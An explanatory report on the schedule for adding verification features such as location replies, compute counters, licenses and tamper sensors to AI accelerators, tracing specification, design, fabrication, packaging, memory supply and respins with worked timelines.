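# How long it takes to add verification features to AI chips

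## The features, the chips and the stages of a schedule

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kinds are the graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centers and the TPUs that Google designs for its own data centers. A verification feature is a function in or around an accelerator that gives outsiders trustworthy evidence about where the chip is, what state it is in or how its owner uses it. Some of these features also limit how the chip can be used. Two quite different groups want verification features.

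One group of features enforces export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but once a chip is abroad, neither its exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

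The other group focuses on treaties. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that rival states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust the others to do the same. An inspector could provide that trust, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it is very hard to find one whom all the major powers would accept. They propose that hardware do part of the inspector's job and report only whether a state kept to the limit.

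For both groups, the date matters about as much as the design. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that companies plan to build enormous data centers by 2030, and that AI development may still run on the same machines afterward. If the chips are installed without the feature, somebody has to add it later or wait for the chips to become obsolete.

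### Four example features

Proposals for verification features run to dozens of designs, but four examples show most of the difficulties.

A signed location reply is a chip's answer to a timed message from a server, and the delay puts an upper bound on the distance between the chip and the server. An export-control agency would want this feature because it can expose chips smuggled into a forbidden country.

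A counter of computing work adds up the operations a chip performs. A treaty partner would want one in order to check that nobody has trained a model with more computation than the treaty allows. Large models train on thousands of chips at once, so the counts have to be combined. Petrie and colleagues imagine doing this with signed receipts. If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, a further receipt can certify the total X + Y + Z, and a last one can certify only that the total is below some limit L. The partner sees only the last receipt and learns nothing else about the model.

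The third feature is a license, which gives the chip an allowance that it uses up as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. A government would want this because a smuggled chip is worth little if nobody will renew its license.

A tamper sensor detects attempts to open or drill into the hardware. Both kinds of government would want it because an owner who can get inside unnoticed may be able to forge the location reply, reset the counter or bypass the license.

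### From die to rack

What people call an "AI chip" is a set of nested layers, and the layer that holds a feature determines which companies have to make changes to add it. NVIDIA's current system, Vera Rubin, is an example.

The innermost layer is the die, a piece of silicon with circuits printed on it. Each Rubin GPU has two large compute dies. Each die is close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. The package joins the compute dies to two smaller dies for input and output and to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Most people mean the package when they say "chip". Two packages share a board with one ordinary processor, the Vera CPU. A compute tray holds two of these boards, along with power delivery, cooling and network cards, and does the job of a server. A rack holds 72 GPUs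 and 36 CPUs, or 18 trays, and special switches link the GPUs so closely that software can treat the rack as one large accelerator.

NVIDIA designs the main chips but owns none of the factories that make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the chips and does much of the advanced packaging. In a November 2026 account of its suppliers, NVIDIA also lists Amkor and SPIL for packaging, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for substrates (the small circuit boards that hold the dies), and Foxconn for contract manufacturing. Samsung, SK hynix and others supply the memory stacks. Taiwanese server makers assemble the finished systems, which cloud companies and AI laboratories then install.

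Putting a counter inside the compute die involves NVIDIA and TSMC, and it requires a new set of masks, the stencils a factory uses to print a chip. Putting a tamper sensor around the package also involves the packaging firms. If the sensor covers a whole tray, the die can stay the same, but the server makers have to make room for the sensor and keep the cooling working.

### Keys, firmware and attestation

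Methods for letting a distant inspector trust what a chip reports usually start with a secret key. A small protected part of the chip, called the root of trust, holds this key, which the owner should not be able to read. The root of trust also checks the first code that runs when the chip powers on.

That code is firmware, the low-level software that runs on a device's own processors. An accelerator has a lot of it. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores separate from the circuits that do the AI arithmetic, and one group of these cores has access to everything in the GPU. The manufacturer signs each firmware release, and a device with secure boot rejects any release without a valid signature. Rollback protection also blocks old releases, so an owner cannot go back to a version with a known vulnerability.

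Attestation builds on this. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip measures the code it has loaded by computing a short digital fingerprint of it, then signs the fingerprint and the random number together. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. The random number shows that the answer is fresh. NVIDIA already offers such a service for Vera Rubin, covering GPUs, CPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers. Its customers mostly want to know that a cloud provider has not interfered with their machines, but the chip could sign a location reply or a count of operations in the same way.

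Anyone who extracts the key can sign anything. The fingerprint also shows only that the manufacturer approved the code, which does little to reassure a treaty partner who suspects the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features inside the chip.

### Four routes into a data center

Petrie and Aarne distinguish four ways of getting a feature onto accelerators, and the choice between them affects the schedule more than anything else.

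The feature can be built into a new chip or its board. There it can best observe what the accelerator is doing, and it is hard for an attacker to alter signals that never leave the die. If the feature is on the same masks as the rest of the chip, nobody can divert chips from production before the feature is added. But this approach requires the chip designer's cooperation, and it doesn't add the feature to accelerators already in use.

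A retrofit adds hardware to accelerators after manufacture, such as a small processor that monitors the accelerator's work, a replacement network card, or an enclosure around the tray. Retrofits depend less on the chip's designer and can reach old machines, provided somebody knows where the machines are. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a few bottlenecks in the supply chain make it possible to equip every new chip, but finding chips already in the field would take declarations by their owners, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which would probably be less reliable.

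Firmware can give new functions to processors already on the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think an update might make existing chips require periodic authorization, which would amount to a license. Some of the work on a counter may also be done already. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that NVIDIA's H100, an earlier GPU, has performance counters for its arithmetic operations, although they were designed for debugging and are not protected against tampering. Secure boot prevents outside parties from installing such firmware without the signature of the component's manufacturer.

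The last route is software on the host computer, the ordinary processor that manages the accelerators. Outsiders can write it without the chipmaker's help. A current example is NVIDIA's own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must now use the tool to prove where their GPUs are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), NVIDIA confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

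Not every route works for every feature. Host software can help show what an accelerator has done, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a license because the owner can run different software. A download can't add a physical sensor around a chip's package.

The faster routes are generally easier to defeat. Firmware and host software rely on whatever protection the accelerator already has, and CNAS notes that commercial designs do not usually defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A determined owner is such an attacker, since the machine is in a private building with nobody watching. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage just as secure boot checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without defenses against this, the check can pass when it should fail.

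The ordering is only rough. Foreign experts may find a small separate module easier to examine than circuits inside a proprietary GPU, so a retrofit could be more trustworthy for a treaty even though it is easier to detach. How much protection the hardware needs also depends on who owns it. A company under domestic regulation would have trouble hiding a large effort to break its own hardware, and Petrie and Aarne think fairly weak protection may be enough there. A government that wants to cheat has more money and can keep its engineers quiet. Even against such a government, Ansari argues, the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use, because absolute tamper-proofing is unrealistic.

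### Three dates and one sum

When somebody says that a feature will be "ready" by a certain year, it is worth asking which date they mean.

The earliest point at which a feature could count as added is the first working chip, when a sample comes back from the factory, engineers switch it on and the feature responds. Customers can't buy the chip yet. Volume shipment comes later, when the maker delivers the chip in large numbers. Later still, the feature reaches a large fleet share, meaning that a large fraction of all installed AI computing capacity has it. An export-control agency starts to get some benefit at volume shipment, because it can track the new chips. A treaty that limits total computing needs a large fleet share or another way to monitor the older chips.

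Vera Rubin shows how far apart the last two dates are. Volume shipments began in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) describes that $20 billion as a record debut. NVIDIA's data-center revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so the new system made up less than a fifth of it. Its share of all the accelerators in service must have been far smaller, because older ones were still running. Its share of new computing capacity was probably higher than its share of revenue, since Rubin GPUs are faster than their predecessors. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), reporting from an NVIDIA conference in Washington, says that shipments had risen to more than 1,000 racks a month by early December. That is about 72,000 GPUs a month.

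Petrie and Aarne treat the delay for a built-in feature as two periods added together, the time to design and manufacture it and the time for older chips to drop out of use. A finer division makes it easier to see where the time goes:

time to a large fleet share = specification + wait for a suitable product + design + manufacture + validation + production ramp + spread

Specification means writing down what the feature must do, precisely enough for engineers to build it. Laws are seldom that precise. According to Newsroom America, the draft Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported accelerators, would accept facility inspections, statements by companies or timed signals as proof of location. Engineers could not design a circuit from that list. For a treaty, the states involved would also have to agree on the text and probably review the design together.

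The wait for the next product is easy to overlook. Every chip project has a design freeze, after which the team accepts no new functions, so even a simple feature has to wait for the next product if its specification arrives a week too late.

Design then turns the specification into a layout and ends at tapeout, when the designer sends the finished layout to the factory. Manufacture, which covers the masks, wafers and packaging, produces the first chips. During validation, engineers test whether those chips work and whether attackers can bypass the feature. A serious fault can require a respin, a corrected version of the chip with some or all of its masks remade. Manufacture and validation then each count twice in the total time. In the production ramp, factories increase output from samples to volume shipments. Spread is the time the new chips take to become a large share of all installed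 chips.

The stages overlap somewhat, since programmers can write firmware while the factory is still making the wafers, and spread begins with the first delivery. Adding up the seven estimates will therefore tend to overstate the total a little, unless there is a respin.

The other routes have different stages. A firmware update for installed accelerators avoids the wait for a new product, its manufacture and the production ramp, but developers still have to specify, program and test the update, then get owners to install it. A retrofit module needs no new accelerator, but the module itself must be designed, manufactured and validated. Technicians must then go from one data center to the next to install it, opening machines that owners would rather keep running.

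## From specification to tapeout

Before a factory prints anything, a chipmaker must specify the feature, wait for a suitable product to put it in, and design it. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors, says that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an analyst's note from Futurum Group, describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tapeout as fast for an advanced accelerator.

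Chipmakers rarely publish how long each step takes. Futurum Group says only that architecture, circuit description, checking and layout each take quarters, meaning at least three months. The steps also overlap and repeat, so the durations below are rough.

### What the specification has to settle

Before engineers can build a counter of computing work, they need to know which operations count, whether a low-precision multiplication counts as much as a high-precision one, how often the chip signs its total, and what happens to the total when the machine loses power. They also need a threat model, which states who might attack the feature, with what resources, and what it has to withstand.

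The threat model can change the hardware. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert cheats, who stop if they are likely to be caught, from overt ones, who would break an agreement openly. Evidence of tampering is enough against a covert cheat, but a device held by an overt one has to disable itself before the cheat can bypass the feature or extract its keys, which requires designing a circuit to disable it.

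Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a device suitable for a treaty, including accurate timekeeping, few false alarms and little delay on the links between chips. Some of these depend on numbers that engineers can't supply, such as how much extra cost is acceptable. Petrie and Aarne guess 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires the feature, and 20 percent if it has high-level support.

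If one government wants one feature, its officials and the chipmakers might settle all this fairly quickly, but even then they may disagree. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a July 2025 letter in which the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before it legislated on location tracking. The groups opposed the bill, so they had a reason to want a long review, but engineers do need some kind of standard.

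A feature that several governments must accept needs a more demanding standard. It has to specify message formats and cryptographic algorithms so that an inspector from any member state can check a reply from any chip. The United States and China have different national standards for digital signatures, so they would have to choose one or put both on the chip.

They would also have to agree on who creates each chip's secret key and at what point in manufacturing, who keeps the list of genuine chips, and who can remove a chip from it. Petrie and Aarne want a device to accept new rules only if enough of the named parties have approved them. An ordinary secure boot checks one manufacturer's signature, but this root of trust would have to hold public keys for several parties and count the valid signatures. Designers often keep such keys in memory that the factory can write only once, so they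 need to know early how many parties to make room for.

The audit plan also affects the circuit design. NVIDIA is unlikely to show foreign inspectors the full design of a GPU. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the monitoring functions in dedicated blocks whose design the company can publish, while the rest stays secret. That only works if the architects keep the blocks separate from the start, so the governments have to decide what their inspectors will see before anyone designs the circuits.

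It is hard to say how long such negotiations would take. For comparison, the US standards agency NIST asked for proposals for quantum-resistant cryptography in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. Eight years is probably too pessimistic for a verification standard, which could mostly use existing algorithms, whereas NIST's effort needed new mathematics. But NIST did not need a rival power's agreement, and writing an international specification could easily take longer than designing the chip.

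Work could start earlier under Petrie and Aarne's proposal, which uses a small general-purpose processor whose rules can change later. Governments could first agree on what must be in silicon, such as the keys, the clock and the processor's access to the accelerator's data, and leave the computing limit and many other details to later firmware. The risk is that the final rules require a measurement that the chip lacks the wiring to make.

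### Architecture and circuit description

Once there is a specification, the chip company has to fit it into its plans for a chip. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the path from first plan to volume production into thirteen stages. In the first, planning, managers set targets for performance, power, area, cost and date, and work out which circuit blocks will be ready in time. They also talk to suppliers about wafers, memory and packaging, because capacity is scarce.

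The architects then produce a block diagram and a rough floor plan that gives each block a share of the die. For a counter, they decide where to tap the signals from the arithmetic units, how to carry the counts to the root of trust, and whether to count every operation or only a sample. Adding a feature takes the least work at this stage, because the architects only have to redo some diagrams and simulations. Wong and colleagues note that area budgets may grow during a project to make room for late additions.

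Engineers then describe the circuit in register transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what every part of the chip does in each clock cycle. The central part of a counter could be a few lines that add the number of operations just finished to a stored total. Most of the work goes into the logic that protects the total from being overwritten, handles errors and passes the total to the signing circuit.

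Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in most large chips is custom work, and that the rest consists of licensed blocks the vendor has already tested. If a vendor sold a standard verification block, several chipmakers could license it instead of each designing their own. They would still have to connect it and test the connections. A change at this stage requires some rewriting, plus new tests for every block it affects.

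### Checking the design

The next step is checking that the RTL does what the specification requires. Chip engineers call this "verification", but it is unrelated to verification features, so "design checking" is a less confusing name.

Design verification, which checks that a chip's design meets its specification, is the largest part of the work between specification and tapeout. Wong and colleagues say it takes up to 70 percent of a project's total effort. *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026) cites industry surveys from 2015 that found it took over half of the design cycle on average. It starts while other engineers are still writing RTL, and on a two-year project it could plausibly last a year.

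Most of the checking is done by simulation. Engineers define which inputs are legal, software generates millions of random combinations of them, and a reference model calculates what the circuit should have done. A full round for a complex chip can include tens of thousands of tests and take thousands of processor-core hours. Engineers run these rounds repeatedly because fixing one block can break another.

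In formal checking, a program tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input and every sequence of states. If the property can fail, the program produces an example. For a counter, one property might be that the total never goes down unless the chip has received a valid signed reset. Random simulation could run for months without hitting the one odd sequence that breaks this rule. Formal methods suit verification features quite well because these features are small and much of what matters about them can be written as rules of this kind.

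A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state, though. It also assumes that the gates behave as designed, so even a perfect proof about the RTL doesn't protect against voltage attacks like the one on secure boot. If the threat model includes such attacks, engineers have to add defenses and test them on real chips.

Checking ends with what Wong and colleagues call RTL freeze, when the team locks the code and allows only bug fixes that pass a strict review. The team must write and check any new feature before then, so the design freeze, which is the effective deadline for new features, comes earlier by however long the feature takes to build. That might be a few months for a small counter, or closer to a year for something that touches every arithmetic unit.

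### Layout, final checks and tapeout

Software now translates the RTL into billions of gates. Engineers place the gates on the die and route the wires between them so that every signal arrives within its clock cycle. When a signal arrives late, they move gates, add buffers or ask the RTL team to restructure the logic. Meanwhile, firmware programmers can run their code on emulators and on reprogrammable chips that imitate the new design.

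Even a tiny feature takes a long time to add this late. The extra gates push others out of place, the moved gates need new wires, and the new wires can delay an unrelated signal. The team then has to repeat the layout work and much of the design checking.

The final checks, called signoff, confirm that the chip meets its timing requirements and power limits, that the layout follows the factory's manufacturing rules, and that it matches the intended circuit. Adding a function after tapeout requires new masks, which takes months and costs tens of millions of dollars for a full set on an advanced process.

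Delay is probably a bigger deterrent than the cost of new masks. Wong and colleagues say that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars, which is plausible given Vera Rubin's $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments. A chipmaker that holds back a flagship product to add a location feature loses far more than the feature costs to design, so it will put the feature in the next product unless a law forces it to wait.

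### The annual cadence and a missed freeze

NVIDIA released Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026, and has announced Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Each design takes longer than a year, so the company has to work on several at once. With two years from concept to tapeout and one tapeout a year, two designs are always in progress and a third is usually being manufactured or tested.

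Its rivals overlap their generations in the same way. AMD says OpenAI's advice about future models shaped its MI400 accelerators and now extends to the MI500 generation. Before OpenAI had deployed its first chip, Jalapeño, it wrote in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the second generation was "deep in development" and the third was taking shape.

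NVIDIA's Feynman can serve as an example, although NVIDIA has not published its internal dates and the ones here are assumptions. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that Rubin taped out in October 2025 and was starting to ship to customers in late August 2026, about ten months later. If Feynman starts shipping in August 2028 and also needs ten months, it will tape out in October 2027. If layout and final checks take six months, RTL freeze will be in April 2027. If writing and checking a small digital feature takes three months before that, the feature's design freeze will be at the start of January 2027.

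| | Specification arrives one month before the freeze | Specification arrives one month after the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Date of specification | December 1, 2026 | February 1, 2027 |
| First product with the feature | Feynman | Feynman's successor |
| Tapeout | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| First shipments | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| Time from specification to first shipments | 20 months | 30 months |

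The second specification comes two months after the first, which delays the feature's release to customers by a year. The delay could be longer, because NVIDIA's "Ultra" products are enlarged or improved versions of the previous year's design. If Feynman's successor is one of these and keeps the same compute dies, it may offer no chance to add circuits to them, and the feature would not reach customers until August 2030, 42 months after the specification.

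The answer also depends on the assumptions. If layout took nine months instead of six, the design freeze would fall in October 2026 and both specifications would miss Feynman. Outsiders can't know the true freeze date, so anyone who wants a feature in a particular product should aim to finish the specification at least half a year before the estimated date.

AMD, Google and NVIDIA freeze their designs at different times, which further complicates a rule that covers every leading accelerator. A specification could arrive in time for one company's next chip and just too late for another's. All new products would then have the feature only after the last company had added it.

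### How far AI had shortened design by late 2026

OpenAI developed Jalapeño, an accelerator for running finished models, with Broadcom, a company that helps customers turn their designs into manufacturable chips. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip went from initial design to tapeout in nine months. It said it believed this was the fastest such development ever for an advanced high-performance chip, and partly credited its own AI models.

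Nine months is the shortest of several possible measures. Shan and colleagues date the tapeout to November 2025, about 16 months after the first hiring for the team in mid-2024. McKay wrote in October 2025, in *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, that the companies had worked together for 18 months. The nine-month count must begin around February 2025. At about that time, TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away!* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI was in the final stages of its first chip and expected to send it to TSMC within months. OpenAI may have started again, or it may be counting from a point when much of the preparation was already done.

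How much time OpenAI saved depends on where the count starts. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, says that OpenAI cut typical timelines in half, which fits the nine-month count. Counting from the first hiring, OpenAI saved only two to eight months against a normal 18 to 24 months, but that count includes building a team from nothing. An established company adding a feature to its next chip already has a team, so nine months is closer to its situation, provided the specification is finished.

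AI's share of the saving is uncertain. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* noted that the companies had not disclosed exactly which tasks the models helped with. OpenAI gave more detail in August 2026, saying that AI helped the team explore different implementations, shortened the design, measurement and checking loops, and optimized the arithmetic circuits. Futurum Group quotes Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, on engineers starting "hundreds" of agents to work overnight on design checking, timing and area. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure and adjust the design tools' settings.

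Jalapeño was also quick to develop because Broadcom had spent a decade developing packaging methods for customers such as Google, and because it did not have to stay compatible with any older chip. Shan and colleagues also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. They point out that Meta's and Microsoft's accelerator programs have not taken off despite a much longer effort, so other companies can't assume a nine-month schedule.

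Evidence about single steps is easier to interpret. When NVIDIA moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits, such as logic gates. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a system called NVCell reduced this from about ten months of work by eight engineers to one night on a single GPU. This saves a lot of labor, but it shortens the schedule only if the rest of the project was waiting for those circuits. A company also redraws them once per process, not for each new feature.

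Google has used AI for floor planning, the step that assigns large blocks to areas of the die. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* says that a system called AlphaChip shortened this step from months to hours and that Google used it for four generations of TPUs. The page promotes a company that AlphaChip's creators later founded, and it doesn't say how much earlier any TPU taped out as a result.

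OpenAI has also used its models to rewrite circuits for AMD. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report of November 2026, which describes gains of up to 14 percent in power, performance and area on important, already heavily optimized blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and would normally take about a year, but the year is an estimate because nobody ran the same project without AI. AMD put some of the changes into chips that it recently sent to the factory. In Jalapeño, the models' changes made the matrix units about 10 percent smaller, which would leave plenty of room for a counter, and tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

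Research systems can now do the whole sequence for small chips. *ChipOmni* (2026) started from a written specification and produced a complete layout for a simple processor with memory and peripherals, without human intervention after the start. The layout passed the final checks. It contains 224,181 standard cells, while AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors, so an accelerator is on the order of a hundred thousand times larger. But a verification feature is much closer in size to ChipOmni's design. The small auditable processor that Petrie and Aarne want beside each accelerator is roughly the kind of chip ChipOmni designed. Agents may soon produce such a block in days, and the slow part would then be connecting it to a huge proprietary chip and checking the result.

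Analog circuit design has been harder to automate. These circuits handle continuously varying voltages, and a chip needs them to detect tampering with its power supply. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) measured how long AI agents took to design several of them. An analog-to-digital converter adapted from an earlier design reached signoff in 18.9 hours, and a clock-generating circuit designed from a specification alone took 52.4 hours. The agents worked with an old 130-nanometer process, which is far easier to design for than the 3-nanometer process of a current accelerator.

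Other tools target the slow steps of commercial projects. *OpenLayout* (2026) uses five agents to plan, carry out and debug physical layout with standard industry software. *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* addresses the translation of written specifications for memory chips into precise models that engineers can test a design against. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reports that Synopsys, one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, planned to make seven design agents generally available by the end of 2026. That would give similar help to chipmakers without their own AI laboratory.

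Speeding up one step has a limited effect on the total, a relation that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a project takes time *T*, and AI makes a fraction *p* of it *s* times faster, the new duration is

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose design checking takes up 60 percent of a 24-month schedule. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project still takes about 15 months. If AI instead only doubles the speed of checking, the project takes about 17 months. Ho's overnight checking agents may therefore shorten the schedule more than a very large improvement in floor planning would.

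Faster design tools may not bring chips out earlier, since companies can use the time saved to design more ambitious ones. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by roughly 50 percent a year and designers' productivity by only about 20 percent, so there is plenty of extra work to fill that time. Faster design could still let NVIDIA accept new functions later in development, even if it keeps to one product a year. In the Feynman example, cutting layout and final checks from six months to three would move the design freeze from January to April 2027, so the specification that arrived in February would be in time.

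## From tapeout to volume shipment

Rubin took ten months to go from tapeout to first shipments. Most of that time went into physical processes, which AI design agents can do little to shorten. Factories and memory makers rarely publish how long each step takes, so several durations below are estimates.

### Masks and wafers

Each mask carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a 3-nanometer design needs roughly 80 masks. An electron beam writes the pattern, then technicians inspect the mask and repair its defects. A full set probably takes one to two months to make, but the factory can start the first wafer after about a month, while the mask shop is still making the masks for later layers.

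The factory builds dozens of large dies at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. For each layer, machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project the mask's pattern onto it and etch away what isn't needed. The lowest layers form the transistors. More than a dozen layers of metal wiring sit above them, with the finest wires at the bottom and the thickest at the top.

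TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3, takes well over 1,000 steps, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts about 25 layers that need extreme ultraviolet light in the first version of N3, almost double the number at 5 nanometers.

A common industry rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, which makes 80 to 120 days, or 11 to 17 weeks, for 80 layers. As a rough check, AnandTech quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, speaking before N3 was ready. He expected production to start in the second half of 2022 but revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because wafers take so long to get through the factory. Evidence for the 2-nanometer process is weaker. An unsourced comment in AnandTech Forums' *Leading Edge Foundry Node advances (TSMC, Samsung Foundry, Intel)* gives 14 weeks from raw wafer to finished wafer. That is in the middle of the rule-of-thumb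 range, so 14 weeks is a reasonable planning figure for both processes.

Because of this delay, a chip can be "in production" months before customers receive it. Tesla taped out its AI5 chip in April 2026, and by July the chip was about to begin production on Samsung's 2-nanometer process (Mujtaba, 2026, *Samsung's 2nm Node Lands Tesla's AI5 Chip at Its Texas Taylor Fab*). Three months is barely enough time for one batch of wafers to go through a factory, so "production" here probably means that Samsung is starting to process wafers in quantity.

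Factory space is also scarce. The newsletter Global Semi Research describes TSMC converting part of an older factory, Fab 15B, to make another 25,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometer process. Even with the building and staff already there, the conversion takes up to a year.

Rubin alone doesn't need that many. At 72,000 GPUs a month, NVIDIA uses 144,000 compute dies. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so NVIDIA would need 2,400 wafers a month if every die worked, and perhaps 4,000 in practice. But the same machines also make phone chips, ordinary processors and other companies' accelerators, so a chipmaker that suddenly needs extra wafers for a corrected design may have to take them from its other products.

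### Wafer test and packaging

When the wafers are finished, a machine touches probes to each die and runs electrical tests, which takes days. The factory can also write a secret key into each chip's root of trust during this step or during the final test after packaging. A treaty might require foreign inspectors to watch the key being written, in which case the parties would have to agree on the procedure before the first production wafers arrive.

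Testing dies before packaging matters because one bad part can ruin an expensive package. A Rubin package combines 12 parts, counting both dies and memory stacks. If each part independently has a 99 percent chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is 0.99¹², or about 89 percent. At 95 percent each, it drops to 54 percent.

For packaging, TSMC places the dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with dense wiring that connects them. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate and adds a lid. The package then goes through final testing at different temperatures and voltages. Together, packaging and final testing probably take four to six weeks. Since 2023, TSMC has repeatedly described its capacity for this kind of packaging as tight, so a company without a reservation could wait much longer.

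### High-bandwidth memory

The high-bandwidth memory takes longer to make than the accelerator's wafers. Each stack consists of several thin memory dies on a base die, with vertical connections running through them. The manufacturer has to make the memory wafers, form the connections, grind the dies thin, stack them and test the result. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in 2024 that this takes more than two quarters.

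Accelerator makers therefore have to order memory before they know whether their chip works. If production packaging starts nine months after tapeout, the memory maker has to start making its wafers by about the third month, when the first accelerator wafers are still in the factory.

A Vera Rubin rack holds 576 memory stacks, so building 1,000 racks a month takes 576,000 stacks. By August 2026, NVIDIA had committed $160 billion to memory purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Shilov reports that its total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. A smaller chipmaker without such contracts could be unable to get memory for its finished accelerators.

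A verification feature inside the compute die doesn't change the memory order. If the feature causes a respin, the memory stacks can stay in storage, although they are already paid for.

### Racks and the production ramp

Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards, build the boards into trays, install the trays in racks and connect their power, network and cooling. They run each finished rack under a heavy load before shipping it. This takes perhaps two to four weeks for an established design and longer for the first racks of a new generation.

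During the ramp, the factory also tries to raise the yield, which is the fraction of dies that work. If the yield rises from 50 to 75 percent, the same number of wafers produces 50 percent more good dies. Low yield can delay volume shipments even when the samples work, because the maker can't produce enough good chips at an acceptable cost.

### Two kinds of respin

If engineers find a fault in the first samples of a chip with a counter for computing work, the repair time depends mostly on whether they can fix the fault by changing only the wiring.

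If a counter's reset signal goes to the wrong gate, engineers may be able to fix it by changing only the metal layers. Designers scatter spare, unconnected gates across a die for such repairs, and engineers can connect a few of them with new wiring. The factory keeps its transistor masks and makes new masks only for the layers that change. It can also use wafers that it stopped after finishing the transistors but before building the affected wiring. Completing those wafers takes perhaps four to eight weeks, depending on which metal layer is the lowest to change.

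If the repair needs more gates than the spares provide, engineers have to change the transistor layers. The factory then needs most or all of a new mask set, has to discard the wafers in progress, and spends another three or four months making new ones. Many companies show this in the chip's version name, so A0 becomes A1 after a wiring change and B0 after a change to the transistors.

The costs differ by even more than the times. If a full set of 80 masks costs $30 million, changing eight would cost $3 million at the average price per mask, and probably less, because the coarse upper layers have cheaper masks. A full respin would cost $30 million plus the discarded wafers, which would add $45 million if 3,000 wafers were in progress at $15,000 each.

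A wiring change can thus repair a verification feature but can seldom add one that the designers left out. It can also often correct a mistake in the first code that the root of trust runs. That code usually sits in read-only memory, and in many designs the pattern of a metal layer determines the memory's contents. Firmware that runs after that first code can be changed without new masks.

A chipmaker could in principle add a late feature to a full respin it needs anyway, but designing and checking the feature would delay an urgent repair.

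### How often the first chips fail

Respins are common. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) is the latest edition of a long-running survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells chip-design software. Of the 320 respondents who worked on custom chips, only 5 percent reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4 percent in 2024.

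Harry Foster, who leads the survey at Siemens, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the first-time success rate was historically around 30 percent. Part of the long decline may come from a change in who answers the survey. Until 2022 the organizers recruited people from industry lists, including members of Siemens's training site. Since 2024 they have used a commercial sample provider and screened people for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against exact comparisons between results from before and after this change. The drop from 14.4 to 5 percent is easier to trust because both surveys recruited in the same way, although many people left some questions blank in 2024.

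The 2026 sample also includes an unusually large number of people who work on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators, so the 5 percent figure is a poor estimate for the average chip but more relevant to accelerators.

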